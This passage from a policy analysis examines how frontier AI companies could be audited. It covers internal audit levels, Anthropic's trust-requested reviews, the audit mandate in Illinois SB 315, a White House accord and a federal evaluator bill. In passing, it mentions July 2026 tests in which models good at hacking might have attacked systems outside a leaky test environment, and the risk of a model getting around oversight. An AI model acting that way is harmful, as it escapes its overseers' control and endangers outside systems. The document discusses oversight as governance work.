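| Auditor required by law | The company, within legal limits | The company | The law, subject to the company's security rules | Illinois from 2028 |
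| Licensed private regulator | The company, from a list of firms that the government has licensed | The company | The terms of the licence | A proposal only |
| Government evaluator | The state | Taxpayers | The law, or the company if testing is voluntary | The EU's power to test models |

A contracted evaluator can be useful without being very independent. METR and Redwood agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards and response out of their investigation, whereas an auditor with a legal right to the records could have insisted on covering them.

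### What an internal auditor would examine

Internal auditors are employees or hired specialists who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how the practice could work at an AI developer. Internal audit is already standard in banks and listed companies. The head of audit identifies the company's main risks and proposes a plan of reviews, which the board approves. The team then tests the controls and tells the board whether they work.

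Gomez and colleagues divide the reviews into three levels. The last column applies their scheme to OpenAI's tests of July 2026.

| Level | What the auditor checks | Cost, and how quickly the findings go out of date | A question about the July tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and safeguards hold up under attack | High cost; quickly | How likely were these models to attack systems outside the test? |
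| System | Whether access limits, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Medium; more slowly | Could an agent reach the internet from the test environment? |
| Governance | Who may decide, who must hear about problems and who can override a safeguard | Low; slowest | Who had to learn of the 27 June alert, and who could stop the test? |

Developers already commission outside tests of their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks the other levels or whether a company complies with its own safety framework. The July failures were largely at those levels. OpenAI was testing its models because it knew they were good at hacking, but it did not know that the test environment leaked or that one team had seen warning signs that another team needed.

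An internal audit team's advantage is that it can, in principle, read incident records, interview staff and inspect code throughout the year. But the team works for the company, and the board may keep its findings private, so a regulator would benefit only indirectly unless it could demand the reports. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit brings in outside specialists for particular reviews and gives them only the access they need.

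### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and elects part of the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic picks the reviewer, but the trust must approve the choice. The company also has to brief the trust regularly, which makes the trust more likely to know when to request a review.

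This reduces a common problem with paid reviewers, because a company that wanted a lenient one would also have to persuade the trust, which does not run the business. A reviewer of a Risk Report also examines whether the company's reasoning is convincing, which is harder to judge than whether staff followed a procedure.

Anthropic itself created the trust, and the arrangement is part of a voluntary policy that the company can amend. The trust can approve or refuse the company's candidate but cannot choose one itself. The policy does not give regulators the right to commission a review, and there is no public sign that the trust has used its power to request one.

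### Illinois requires audits and New York does not

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It mostly resembles California's law and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the independent audit as the law's most notable addition, along with stronger duties on internal whistleblowing.

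A large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. It must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may impose security and confidentiality procedures. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" (Wilson Sonsini) and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

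Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. METR (2026) notes that the company must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

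Lawyers disagree about what the state receives. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the full audit goes to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, while Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes the shared reports as summarised and redacted. If officials get only the redacted version, the company will still control what they read about its failures. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

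New York's RAISE Act will not require an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that the state's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Latham & Watkins also find no equivalent in New York or California. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, but this seems to be a mistake.

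OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the Illinois bill, while its opponents focused on the cost. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford an auditor. Kudon's objection would be stronger if a later law lowered the threshold.

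### The White House accord and the federal proposal

Voluntary audits may start sooner under the accord of 29 September, which commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) to four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the layers as safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both.

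On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. The board committees will "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, in the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

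The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, sees a large loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but the question is fair, because the companies have promised to hire an auditor without promising that anyone will check the auditor's work.

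The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would not depend on the companies for pay, and could see a problem as it developed instead of reading about it in an annual report. The publication Transformer reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

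Such an evaluator would learn more if it had access to research systems and incident records as well as finished models. It would also need a mandate to check the company's promises, which the government testers of GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Its superiors would need to stand firm when a company objects, which the superiors of the Federal Aviation Administration's experts did not always do with Boeing.

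### What an audit against a weak standard can prove

An Illinois auditor will measure a company mainly against the company's own framework. If that framework allows any release whose risk the company considers acceptable, a careless company can pass by documenting its opinion. Inspectors in American meat plants had a similar problem, and Gallagher expects the same problem in an audit of Anthropic's binding framework.

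Audits would still catch some of what happened in 2026. When xAI released the multi-agent mode of Grok 4.20 without the honesty score that its binding framework relied on, an auditor could have recorded the gap without a difficult judgment. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to early drafts and the Safety Advisory Group's records could have checked OpenAI's account of what its table meant. An Illinois framework must describe how the developer handles catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, so an auditor would have grounds to ask about experiments like those of July.

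The "substantially complied" test allows leniency in these cases, since an auditor might decide that one missing score or one disputed table row does not outweigh general compliance. How much this matters will depend largely on whether auditors list individual departures or give only an overall opinion.

An annual schedule is another weakness. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three models and rewrite its framework between audits. Governance reviews stay useful for longer than tests of a particular model, so they are better suited to a yearly audit. For models, Gomez and colleagues discuss quarterly, continuous and rapid one-off reviews, though these slow down the teams that must cooperate with them.

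Jon Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told reporters in Illinois that audits and transparency rules should be a foundation for accountability, not its upper limit. The recommendations that Illinois requires could help strengthen accountability further. If an auditor reports that a threshold is too vague to audit, a company that keeps it will know that the state may have read the criticism.

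### Independence, expertise and secrets

Illinois forbids a financial interest between the auditor and the developer, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. Auditors could therefore face strong pressure to please developers, because only a handful of companies are large enough to need the audit, and a firm that specialised in AI safety might lose a large share of its income if it lost one client. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself or requiring its consent before a company replaces one. Anthropic's trust performs a similar function within one company.

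Evaluators who take no fee can depend on the company too, because they need it to keep giving them access. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, which declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators. A legal right of access would let evaluators criticise a company without risking future access.

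The shortage of qualified people is most serious for model testing, which requires AI safety specialists and secure access to the company's systems. Gomez and colleagues judge that ordinary security and IT auditors can do much of the auditing of the systems around the models, and that governance reviews need few special tools. Companies could therefore start with these two kinds of audit without waiting for more specialists. However, a company could buy whichever kind of audit is easiest to staff and present it as proof that its models are safe.

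Giving auditors access puts secrets at risk, because an auditor who can see model evaluations, code and security weaknesses becomes another target for spies and competitors. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a controlled room from which they cannot copy anything, and limiting how long and how much they can read. These measures slow an audit but address most of this risk. OpenAI's secrets also faced more ordinary threats. *The New York Times* reported that independent researchers had found bugs exposing employees' internal messages, so a good security audit might protect more secrets than it put at risk.

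Confidentiality rules can also stop employees from being frank with an auditor. SB 53 does not list outside auditors among the people to whom a covered employee may safely report. An engineer who volunteers information the company has not cleared could face the same accusation as the three OpenAI researchers. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list, which would do companies little harm if the auditor already has a duty of secrecy.

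Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators addresses several of these objections. The government would set the required outcomes, so a company could no longer pass by writing itself an easy standard. A regulator that approved unsafe practices could lose its licence, which would give it a reason to resist a valuable client. Regulators could pay specialists more than the government does, and their licences could set rules for handling secrets. But the proposal relies on competition between regulators, and there may not be enough qualified people to staff several of them. The government would also need its own experts to notice when a regulator had become too lenient.
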